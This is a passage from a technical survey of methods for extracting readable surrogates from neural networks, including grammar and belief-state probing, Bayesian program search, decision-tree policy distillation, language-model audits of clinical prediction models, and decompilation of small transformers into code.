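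To see what the network represented at each step, Parley trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict the hidden grammar symbols from the network's activations. The symbol needed for each new step became readable at about the time the error fell. In the fully trained networks, the most abstract symbol was readable only from around the middle layer onwards, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last word. This order matches an inside pass followed by an outside pass. When all the training sentences had the same tree shape, a three-layer network instead handled one level of the grammar per layer.

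*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) explains how a network could discover such symbols without seeing a tree. The task was to predict the tree's top symbol from the sentence. If two pairs of adjacent words have the same parent symbol, they have the same statistical relationship with the top symbol. An algorithm can therefore group pairs and triples by this relationship, replace each group with a new symbol, and repeat this one level up. The number of examples it needs grows only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules. Convolutional networks and transformers needed about as many examples as this analysis predicts.

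However, the explanation depends on the grammar. The rules were random, and every pair or triple had only one possible parent. Parley and colleagues cite earlier work that found that, in a simpler version of the model, learning becomes practically impossible if the rules are chosen to remove the helpful correlations.

Learning in stages isn't universal either. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers to predict every symbol, using grammars that allow recursion, and the networks learned all parts of the grammar in parallel. Deep recursion was the main weakness, even of networks that performed well overall. They also prove that the KL divergence between a grammar and a network is a sum of contributions from the parts of the grammar. In the toy example, verbs agree 99% of the time in the training text but 95% of the time in the network's output.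 If the frequencies of "cat" and "dogs" are correct, the whole divergence of 0.025 nats comes from the agreement rule. For a surrogate grammar, the same calculation would show which rules need correction.

### Belief states in hidden Markov models

The same kind of test can use text generated by a hidden Markov model. The best predictor then tracks a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. For the automaton with the states "long" and "short", the belief state is (0.5, 0.5) after the a, (0.643, 0.357) after one b and (0.764, 0.236) after two. These points lie on a line between certainty of "short" and certainty of "long". With three hidden states, the belief states lie inside a triangle and can form intricate shapes.

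Earlier work had found these shapes in the activations of toy transformers trained on such data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for them in six open language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. Without training the models on the task, they gave them prompts of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model. Across 40 such hidden Markov models, a linear probe at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief state. When the researchers randomly shuffled the belief states across positions, the probes explained almost none of the variation.

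Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that the probe reads. When they set it to encode the correct belief state, the models predicted about as well as before, but an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse. This is strong evidence that the models use the information, though the researchers deliberately chose sources that the models could predict well.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the algorithm behind language models' predictions. They compared 12 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov sources. No single algorithm matched the models in every case. In a closer study of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the best match was a predictor that uses only the last few symbols. Changing the model's activations to fit this predictor shifted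 its output more reliably than changing them to fit the alternatives.

The two studies are compatible, because recent symbols usually determine most of the belief state. Even Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that uses about the last four symbols. A hidden Markov model may therefore be a good short description of the network's behaviour without being its mechanism. The hidden Markov model and the actual mechanism would give different predictions for a sequence in which the decisive clue appeared many symbols earlier.

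Dai and colleagues also show that a network may not use information that a probe can read from it. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, a probe could read the belief state well, but replacing the activations didn't steer the predictions at all. Parley's evidence for inside–outside computation comes from probes, so it shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

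When the source is known, researchers can also measure which parts of it a network failed to learn. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, trained small transformers and LSTMs on text from known probabilistic automata and calculated the KL divergence separately for each state. On the states that track whether the number of b's is odd, the LSTM's divergence fell to about a tenth of the transformer's as examples became more common. They had to control the number of examples directly, because automata that rarely visit a state also differ in other ways, such as the length of their strings. In one experiment, ignoring this reversed the apparent effect of having more examples.

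### Networks trained on natural text

In all these tests, the researchers knew the true grammar. They had the correct label for every sentence, so they could train a probe for a particular symbol. They could also calculate the lowest possible error, which let them tell when a network had learned the whole grammar. Nobody has such labels for English or can calculate the lowest possible error for it. Parley notes that researchers have identified some circuits for syntax in real language models, but that this often takes manual intervention and human judgement.

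Linguists' annotations can replace the missing labels, but a probe trained on them tests only whether the network represents the linguists' categories. The network may use different categories that usually coincide with these, just as `singular` and `about_a_cat` coincide in the toy example. A better test is to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the grammar predicts, especially on sentences where the two sets of categories disagree.

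Measuring the KL divergence between the network and a surrogate grammar doesn't require the true grammar, but interpreting the result is harder without it. With a synthetic source, a divergence of 0.5 nats per sentence means the surrogate is wrong or the network has not learned the source. With English, it could also come from what the network has learned about facts, style or topic, which no grammar of reasonable size would contain.

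Controlled tests are still useful for checking an extraction method before using it on natural text, particularly if the person extracting the grammar hasn't seen the original. One researcher could write a grammar and train a network on it, and another could try to recover the rules from the network alone, as in the auditing game that Olah's team played. The grammar should include rare rules and exceptions of the kind that matter to an auditor.

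## Searching for a program that matches the whole input–output behaviour

Automaton learning and grammar recovery each produce one form of surrogate. A more general approach is to define a space of possible programs, score each candidate on its simplicity and its fit to the network's outputs, and search for the program with the highest score. The target can be a whole network or a part as small as one attention head.

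### Scoring a candidate

Suppose a small network approves or rejects loan applications, and we have recorded its answers to 100 of them. Two candidate surrogates are:

```
A:  if income > 30,000:               approve with probability 0.9
    otherwise:                        approve with probability 0.1

B:  if income > 30,000 and age > 20:  approve with probability 0.9
    otherwise:                        approve with probability 0.1
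```

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a program h after seeing the network's answers y₁, …, yₙ to the inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

P(h | answers) ∝ P(h) × P(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, h)

The first factor is the prior, and the product of the others is the likelihood. A probabilistic grammar can supply the prior by generating programs as it would sentences. In this example, a condition has probability 0.7 of being a single test and probability 0.3 of being a test joined by "and" to another condition. Each test combines one of ten features with one of ten thresholds, so it has probability 0.01. Program A has a prior of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Program B has a prior of 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.000021, which is about 333 times smaller.

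For each answer, the likelihood gains a factor of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.1 if the program predicted the opposite. Correcting one wrong prediction therefore multiplies the likelihood by nine. Two corrections multiply it by 81, which is too little to make up for a prior 333 times smaller, but three multiply it by 729. In logarithms, the comparison looks like this:

| Program | Correct predictions | Log prior | Log likelihood | Score |
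|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | −4.96 | −32.51 | −37.47 |
| B, if it corrects two | 92 of 100 | −10.77 | −28.11 | −38.88 |
| B, if it corrects three | 93 of 100 | −10.77 | −25.92 | −36.69 |

This score is the negative of the total description length used earlier to compare sets of concepts. More data can justify a longer program. If the age test corrects two answers in every 100, program B scores lower than program A after 100 queries but is about 20 times as probable as A after 200.

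If the network returns probabilities instead of single answers, we can average each log-likelihood term under those probabilities. Ranking programs by fit is then the same as ranking them by KL divergence.

### Searching the space

A search can score every program in a small grammar, starting with the shortest. The loan grammar allows 100 conditions with one test, 10,000 with two and a million with three, so scoring them all soon becomes impractical.

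Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples programs instead of listing them all. It starts from one program, repeatedly replaces a random part with newly generated code, and usually keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a worse program, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, used this method to model how people learn categories of invented shapes from a few examples. They ran three chains of 100,000 steps for each set of examples and kept the 200 best programs. Their likelihood penalises programs that are too general. If one program can generate 4 figures and another can generate 40, each example that fits both is ten times as likely under the first.

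The model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with people's judgements. The correlation fell to 0.84 when Zhou and colleagues removed variables from the grammar, because some of the categories, such as "two copies of any shape", need a variable. The same calculation works with a network's outputs in place of human judgements. Keeping many programs also helps distillation, because the inputs on which the best programs disagree are good ones to query the network on next.

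Perov and Wood (2014), in *Learning Probabilistic Programs*, searched for programs that make random draws. Computing the likelihood of such a program can be infeasible, so they ran each candidate many times and compared its samples with the target distribution, for instance by mean and variance. They set the grammar's probabilities by counting how often each construction occurred in programs written by people, excluding the program they hoped to rediscover.

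The search found an exact program for a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. A person would draw a number between 0 and 1 and check whether it is below p. The program found by the search draws a number between p − 1 and p, divides p by it, takes a square root and checks whether the result exceeds 1. A reader has to work out why this gives the right probability. The program for the gamma distribution combined nested draws and arithmetic in a way that was hard to follow even after manual simplification, and the one for the beta distribution fitted poorly. Perov and Wood acknowledge that MCMC is little more than a random search on problems like these. According to the thesis *Applications of Probabilistic Programming* (2016), the grammar could also generate programs that people can read, but the search didn't find them.

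A language model trained on a lot of human code can propose more natural candidates, though it is less good at choosing precise numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model therefore wrote the code for a controller, and a numerical optimiser then adjusted every constant in it. On a simulated four-legged robot, this raised the reward from 62 to 181, and the search reached its target scores with less than a tenth as many steps. The optimiser adjusted the constants to increase reward, but it could equally fit them to a network's outputs.

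### Imitating a trained agent

Distilling an agent's policy, the function that chooses its action in each state, is harder because those actions determine which states come next. A surrogate trained only on states that the network visits may make a small mistake, reach a state unlike those in its training data, and then make larger mistakes.

An earlier method, DAgger, deals with this by running the surrogate and recording what the network would have done in the states the surrogate reaches. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds on DAgger with VIPER, an algorithm that produces decision trees. VIPER trains its first tree on states that the network visits. In each later round, it runs the latest tree, labels the states the tree visits with the network's actions, adds them to the data and trains a new tree. At the end, it keeps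 the best tree from all the rounds.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward. The weight is the value (expected future reward) of the network's chosen action minus the value of the worst action. If a state has two actions with values of 100 and 99, the weight is 1. If the values are 100 and 20, the weight is 80, and the state appears 80 times as often in the training data. On the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the original network's perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. The network's input was the screen, but the tree's input was seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, so people had already chosen its concepts.

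A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a cart, a task for which the network had one hidden layer. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a solver can prove properties of them. In a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, the solver found a starting position from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so an auditor who inspected only the tree would have blamed the network for a flaw that the extraction introduced. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and proved that it never loses, but the proof doesn't cover the network, which may have other flaws.

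Weighting by value can lead to choosing a less faithful surrogate. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy agrees with the best policy at almost every step but misses the crucial turn and gets no reward, while another disagrees at almost every step but gets nearly the maximum reward. VIPER's weighting ranks the second policy higher, which suits building a controller but not predicting what the network will do.

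Later work found other limits. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the trees perform badly when no tree approximates the network well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to standard trained networks. On simple tasks, the trees and networks earned nearly equal rewards. On the half-cheetah, the tree earned 5,023 points and the network 8,898, a much wider gap than VIPER's, though this network was also much stronger than the one VIPER used. On one version of a lunar landing task, the tree earned 233 points and the network 149, so the tree can't be a close copy of the network.

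A few studies measure agreement directly. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with 199 nodes to imitate a neural network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, while a random forest with 190,628 nodes matched it in 63.3%. In this case, the more readable surrogate was also more faithful.

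*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) reports a short formula that matched the actions of a small artificial-life network on all but 3 of 512 random test inputs. Agreement may differ on the inputs the agent normally encounters. Faithful decision trees can be too large to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 to 4,200 internal nodes for each agent.

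Most of these trees give a single action at each leaf, so they make no random choices. Storing, at each leaf, the share of its training examples with each action would turn the tree into a probabilistic program, and one could then compare its probabilities with the network's.

### Programs that never consult a network

The name "program distillation" can be misleading. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write control programs for 27 simulated tasks, test them in the environment and revise them. The best model's programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with two hidden layers of 64 units scored 0.656 after training on the same tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

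The programs are short and fast, and on average they perform better than the networks. They are not surrogates for the networks, because the search keeps a revision only if it raises the task score and never compares the program's actions with those of a PPO network. The "teacher" is the language model, which supplies knowledge of the task, but nobody checks whether the program acts as the language model would. The result is evidence that readable programs can perform these tasks well, but it is not evidence of what any trained network does.

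The method could still be useful for distillation if agreement with a network replaced the task score. In Zheng and colleagues' searches, the first successful revision accounted for an average of 69% of a run's total gain. Changes to a program's structure succeeded about as often as changes to its numbers, but were over five times as likely to produce at least a quarter of the total gain. Searches for surrogates may behave differently, since a program can often earn a high reward without reproducing a network's quirks.

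### Surrogates from queries

A surrogate for a network that makes predictions can be a formula fitted to its answers. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three large language models to estimate the kidney function of 20,000 simulated patients, then fitted a formula to each model's estimates, using the same form as a standard clinical equation. An older version of that equation raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since rejected. The fitted formulas raised it by 15.3% for GPT-4, 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers chose the variables and the form of the equation in advance, so they could answer a specific question about a very large network but not describe the rest of its behaviour.

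A language model can also choose the queries and write the formula itself. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this with GPT-6 Astra on networks of 105 to 38,401 weights. They trained the networks on simulated patient data, most of which contained one artificial relationship, such as a risk that rises only above a certain laboratory value. Given the weights but no tools, Astra became unreliable at 3,457 weights. When it could run code, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, whether the code had access to the weights or only to the network's predictions. In the prediction-only runs, its formulas explained 92% to 98% of the variation in the networks' predicted log-odds of death.

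The surrogates also reproduced small irregularities that the networks had picked up in training but that were absent from the data-generating process. A doctor might mistake these irregularities for medical findings.

### An audit of 32 clinical models

In a second study, reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) moved from simulated to real patients. They trained four kinds of model on data from a trial of people with acute stroke, using 25 variables such as age, blood pressure and loss of speech. Each kind of model predicted death within six months and, separately, death or dependency at six months. The neural networks were small, with one or two hidden layers of 8 to 32 units.

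Besides these eight clean models, Liu and Yang made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. A third underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their visual field, by 1 unit of log-odds, which turns a risk of 40% into about 20%. Another third reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The tool that answered the queries added these flaws to the models' outputs, so the flaws were not in the networks' weights.

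GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could only run code and obtain predictions for any patients it invented. For every model, it wrote a surrogate that summed linear terms, terms that begin at a threshold, and products of two variables. For comparison, an analyst's surrogate used two interactions and smooth curves for the continuous variables. The table gives the average absolute difference in log-odds between each surrogate and the audited model, for patients who joined the trial later.

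| Audited model | Language model's surrogate | Analyst's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.126 | 0.186 |

If the network predicts a risk of 20%, an upward error of 0.269 raises it to 24.7%, while the average error of 0.126 raises it to 22.1%. Astra's surrogates were least faithful on the neural networks, and their proportional advantage over the analyst's surrogates was also smallest there. The other kinds of model are built from curves, steps or a few interactions, which a sum of simple terms can imitate more easily. Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be the hardest to imitate.

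Astra's surrogates were more accurate but longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. Every term uses a variable that doctors have a name for, but few people could keep 128 terms in mind. Liu and Yang describe the result as something one can test, not as an account a clinician can understand at a glance.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It found all the subgroups and steps, and its three misses were all on the same model, a logistic regression with the smallest reversal. One of the flaws it found, a reversed effect of unconsciousness, changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. A sample of typical patients would contain few such cases, but an auditor that invents its own patients can make any number of them unconscious. Rare behaviour that depends on an unusual combination of inputs would be harder to find.

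Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well Astra would find an unexpected kind.

Astra also reported many other problems, and more on clean models than on flawed ones. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects, while 15% of all the checkable reports described effects that were absent from the model. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. This ranking helps only if the model has a serious flaw, because 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem. However, the reports are easy to check, since each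 is a claim about predictions that further queries can test.

A relationship in the model may not hold in patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. After Liu and Yang discarded the relationships that failed a test on the training data, 33% of the remainder held, about the same as the 30% for candidates from an ordinary regression that used no language model.

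## Translating the weights of small networks into code

Decompilation translates a network's weights into code, so the code can show how the network reaches its answers. A search that compares only outputs may find a program that gives the same answers by a different method. The published successes concern small networks, many of which researchers built specifically to make the translation possible.

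### MIPS and recurrent networks

An early method called MIPS turns a recurrent network into a Python program. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested it on 62 simple tasks with lists of bits or integers, such as adding two binary numbers. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that made no errors on a large test batch. A hidden state of one number was enough for 16 tasks, and the largest hidden state had 81 numbers.

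The weights of such a network look random even when its task is simple, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state and halving the output weights leaves the output unchanged. MIPS converts the weights to a simpler equivalent form, then rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of an integer to that integer. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Its program stores the five numbers and returns `a+b+c+d+e`, while the version generated without simplifying the weights contains lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`.

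MIPS then runs the network on many inputs and examines the hidden states. For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. For other tasks, the states lie on a grid and MIPS has to find its spacing. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network's update rule is now a table of bits or integers, and MIPS looks for the shortest formula that reproduces it. For binary addition, where c and d are the next bits of the two numbers and b is the carry, the result was:

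```
output     = b xor c xor d
next carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
```

This is the ordinary method of adding column by column and carrying.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, did not. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples alone. A task counted as solved only if the program made no errors. The networks also made no errors in testing, so the successful programs agree with them on inputs like those tested. The results don't show how well MIPS would reproduce a network's mistakes, because Michaud and colleagues excluded every task on which training failed to produce a perfect network.

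Noise caused some of the failures. If the hidden states don't fall neatly on a grid, a few entries in the table are wrong and no short formula fits. Other networks, such as those that had to find the most frequent digit, stored information as continuous quantities, which a finite table can't represent. The search also grows quickly because MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to strings of bits. There are 24 possibilities for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

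### Transformers trained to become programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, made the translation easy by restricting the network before training it. Each component of a Transformer Program writes its output to a separate, named variable, whereas the components of an ordinary transformer add their outputs to a shared vector, where different pieces of information overlap. An attention head compares one variable with another and either copies a value from a single matching position or counts the matches. A feedforward layer is a lookup table with two inputs. Because training requires gradual changes, the network starts with a weighted mixture of the options for each choice and slowly settles on one. A fixed procedure then prints the trained network as Python code.

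The code does exactly what the trained network does, but the network has to be trained under restrictions that reduce accuracy, so the code isn't a surrogate for a network that already existed. Friedman and colleagues trained programs of up to three layers on seven algorithmic tasks, with sequences of at most 16 symbols. Five programs got more than 99% of the output symbols right, while the one that ranks symbols by frequency got 76%. Standard transformers were more accurate on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But on natural text, one program marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles with an F1 of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer.

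The programs can be hard to understand even though every line is readable. A program that sorts up to eight symbols is about 300 lines long, not counting the weights of its final step. One of its rules checks whether the input contains a 1 when choosing early outputs, or a 4 when choosing late ones. If the symbol is there, the rule makes it a more likely output at that position. A reader can follow this rule but would hardly recognise it as part of a sorting algorithm.

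Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found more serious problems when they scored complete answers instead of single symbols. Their best initial program for adding numbers of one or two digits got 75% of the symbols right but only 2.7% of the answers. Another program, which counts how often each symbol occurs in a list, made no errors on a random test sample, but a formal verifier found that it returned six for a list of seven 4s. Its code showed that it counted seven correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the network five times. All five new networks were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs.

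Reading the code was less useful for the two programs that rank symbols by frequency, which each have 96 learned components and over 2,000 lines of code. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but one of the programs returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in second place to a single count. Without that count, the program gave 3 a score of 15.89 and 4 a score of 15.80. The count correctly recorded that 4 occurs four times, but its learned weights lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45. Every variable in this explanation has a clear meaning, but the code doesn't show why the weights have these values. Lee and colleagues explained individual errors this way but did not recover the whole algorithm.

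Replacing mixtures with single choices can also destroy what the network has learned. Partway through training, one addition network was right 90.5% of the time while still using mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point was right only 14.2% of the time.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which keeps separate variables but lets them hold any number, so the extracted programs can do arithmetic with decimals. Its attention heads only copy a number from one position to another. Small feedforward units do all the arithmetic, each usually taking two numbers and returning one.

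Annealing makes the network's choices discrete by gradually lowering a temperature that divides the scores of the options. Suppose a unit can read one of two variables, with scores of 2 and 1. Without the random noise that sampling adds, a softmax gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48 at the starting temperature of 10, and 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. At the final temperature of 0.1, the first variable has a weight of 0.99995, so the unit in effect reads only that variable.

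Zhang and colleagues translate the attention heads by testing two hypotheses about them. The first is that a head always copies from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position. The second is that it copies the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. They record what the head attends to on validation data and accept a hypothesis if it fits often enough. Some heads fit neither, but their effects on these tasks were negligible or redundant.

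For each feedforward unit, the method uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the unit's recorded inputs and outputs. The method then assembles the program by starting from the final answer, dropping variables with very small weights, and replacing each remaining variable with its formula until only the input is left.

One network's task was to detect whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With x as the current bit and y as the previous one, the formula for its feedforward unit was 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61. The final step multiplies this by −0.56 and adds 0.17x + 0.17y. Multiplying out gives about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, which is very close to x + y − 2xy. That expression equals 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

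The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. On five tasks with decimals, such as computing the height of a falling object, the typical error was below 0.01. MIPS can't handle these tasks. However, Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks with a suitable formula.

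A network's design can determine which program it learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally computes y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the feedforward units, the network instead learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. Both programs are correct, so an extracted program is weak evidence about how a differently built network does the same task.

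### Decompiling ordinary transformers with D-RASP

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates in the opposite direction, compiling programs written in RASP into transformer weights. These transformers make good test cases because the program behind each one is known, and several researchers have built decompilers to recover it from the weights. But Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the network's vectors, which ordinary training doesn't do, so a decompiler that works on Tracr's networks may fail on trained ones.

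Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompiled transformers that they had trained by standard methods. The networks had the same design as GPT-2 but only one to four layers, up to four attention heads per layer, and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. According to a summary for general readers by Bakalova (2026), the researchers wanted to find out whether trained transformers actually contain short RASP programs. Earlier work had linked such programs to length generalisation, which is success on strings longer than those in training, but had not established whether trained transformers contain them.

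The target language, D-RASP, starts with two variables: the symbol at each position and the position itself. The operation `select` scores pairs of positions, and `aggregate` uses these scores to average a variable over the current and earlier positions. An element-wise operation transforms the values at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does. `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

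The translation relies on a transformer's vectors being sums. Each vector starts as the sum of a part for the symbol and a part for the position. An attention score multiplies two such vectors, which expands, like (a + b)(c + d), into four products that compare symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol and position with position. D-RASP puts each product on its own line. The translation absorbs the network's internal coordinates, which usually mean nothing to a reader, into matrices whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions.

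Layer normalisation complicates the translation because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. This divisor depends on the whole vector, so the vector's parts can't be translated separately. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a learned constant and check whether the network still gives the same answers. If it does, the rest of the translation is exact.

An exact translation is rarely readable, though. For a network with one layer and four heads, it has 56 lines:

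- 16 to score pairs of positions (four products for each head)
- 8 to average symbols and positions (two for each head)
- 10 for the feedforward layer, one for each variable so far
- 20 to turn all the resulting variables into scores for the next symbol
- 2 for a constant term and the final softmax

With four heads, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. In the fourth layer, each head compares 2,000 variables with one another, which takes four million lines per head. The exact translation of a network with four layers and four heads therefore has 16,201,616 lines.

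#### Pruning and simplifying the program

Causal pruning removes the lines that make no difference to the answers. Each connection in the network gets a gate that can replace the information passing through it with a constant. Huang and colleagues train the gates to minimise the KL divergence between the original network and the pruned one, plus a penalty for every connection that stays open. This is the objective L + λR again, with the number of open connections as the measure of complexity. To avoid writing out the millions of lines, they first prune whole components, then the paths between the remaining components, and finally the individual products in the attention scores.

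Different penalties produce programs of different lengths, and the researchers keep the shortest one that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. The program matches the network on an input only if both give the same top answer at every position where training required an answer.

In the last step, the researchers try to replace the remaining matrices with named ones from a library, such as "same symbol" or "previous position". They accept a replacement if match accuracy stays above 95% of its value after pruning. They also try to replace feedforward operations with simple functions, such as one that keeps only the largest entry. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, they simplify it to a few whole numbers where possible, and a person has to work out what it does.

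#### The most frequent symbol

One of the shortest programs comes from networks trained to name the most frequent letter in a string:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k),
                     special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the string is "obro", with a start marker before it and a separator after it. The first line has no selector (`s=[]`), so it weights all six symbols equally and computes their shares. The letter o has a share of 2/6, and b and r have 1/6 each. In the second line, `q==k` means that each letter's score depends only on its own share, multiplied by a large constant. The `special_op` setting stops the program from outputting a marker, which would otherwise tie with the letter in a one-letter string. After the softmax in the third line, o has the highest probability.

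Exact translations of a one-layer network and a four-layer network had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively, but Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent three-line programs from both. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to the length of the program needed to replace it on a simple task.

The other programs also use recognisable methods. To copy a list of distinct numbers, a network finds where the number it has just written appeared earlier and returns the number that followed it. Another network handles brackets nested up to four deep. It computes the shares of opening and closing brackets rather than counting them directly. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, its share corresponds to a count of one. The network allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share.

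A program with few lines can still contain a lot to read. The sorting program has five lines, but one of them contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, or 22,500 entries, not counting those for the markers. The matrix is understandable only because its entries follow a pattern, with the highest values for numbers slightly larger than the current one.

### Which transformers can be decompiled

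Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalisation on strings of up to 150. The figures in the table are numbers of tasks, based on the network that generalised best on each task.

| Type of task | Best network generalised | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
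| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

They also tried to decompile other networks trained on several algorithmic tasks, and succeeded with all of those that generalised and none of the others. The same pattern appeared within a single training run. After 1,400 steps, one network copied 99.9% of the short lists correctly but only 81% of those with more than 100 symbols, and decompilation failed. Decompilation succeeded on the finished network, which copied 99.1% of the long lists correctly.

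This supports the idea that networks generalise to longer strings because they have learned a short program. But some networks may have failed to decompile because they give erratic answers on long strings, which a short program can hardly match. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short strings and poor on long ones, and required the program to match the network only on the short ones. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The other three still could not, so erratic answers don't explain every failure.

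Failure also doesn't prove that no short program exists. The five formal-language networks that generalised but could not be decompiled all relied on the changing divisor in layer normalisation. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Depth three is no harder to describe than depth four, so the obstacle was probably how this network had learned the task.

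### Decompilation by language models

In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can read and write the weights of small networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days testing these claims for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a note from the Alan Turing Institute. They had Astra write the weights of a network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout, then asked Astra and another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to translate these weights into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or the game.

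Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also describe the same strategy, in which two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Astra took about four minutes and Opus 5.5 about six. The two models also decompiled much weaker networks that other language models had written, and the resulting programs reproduced the networks' flaws in every state tested.

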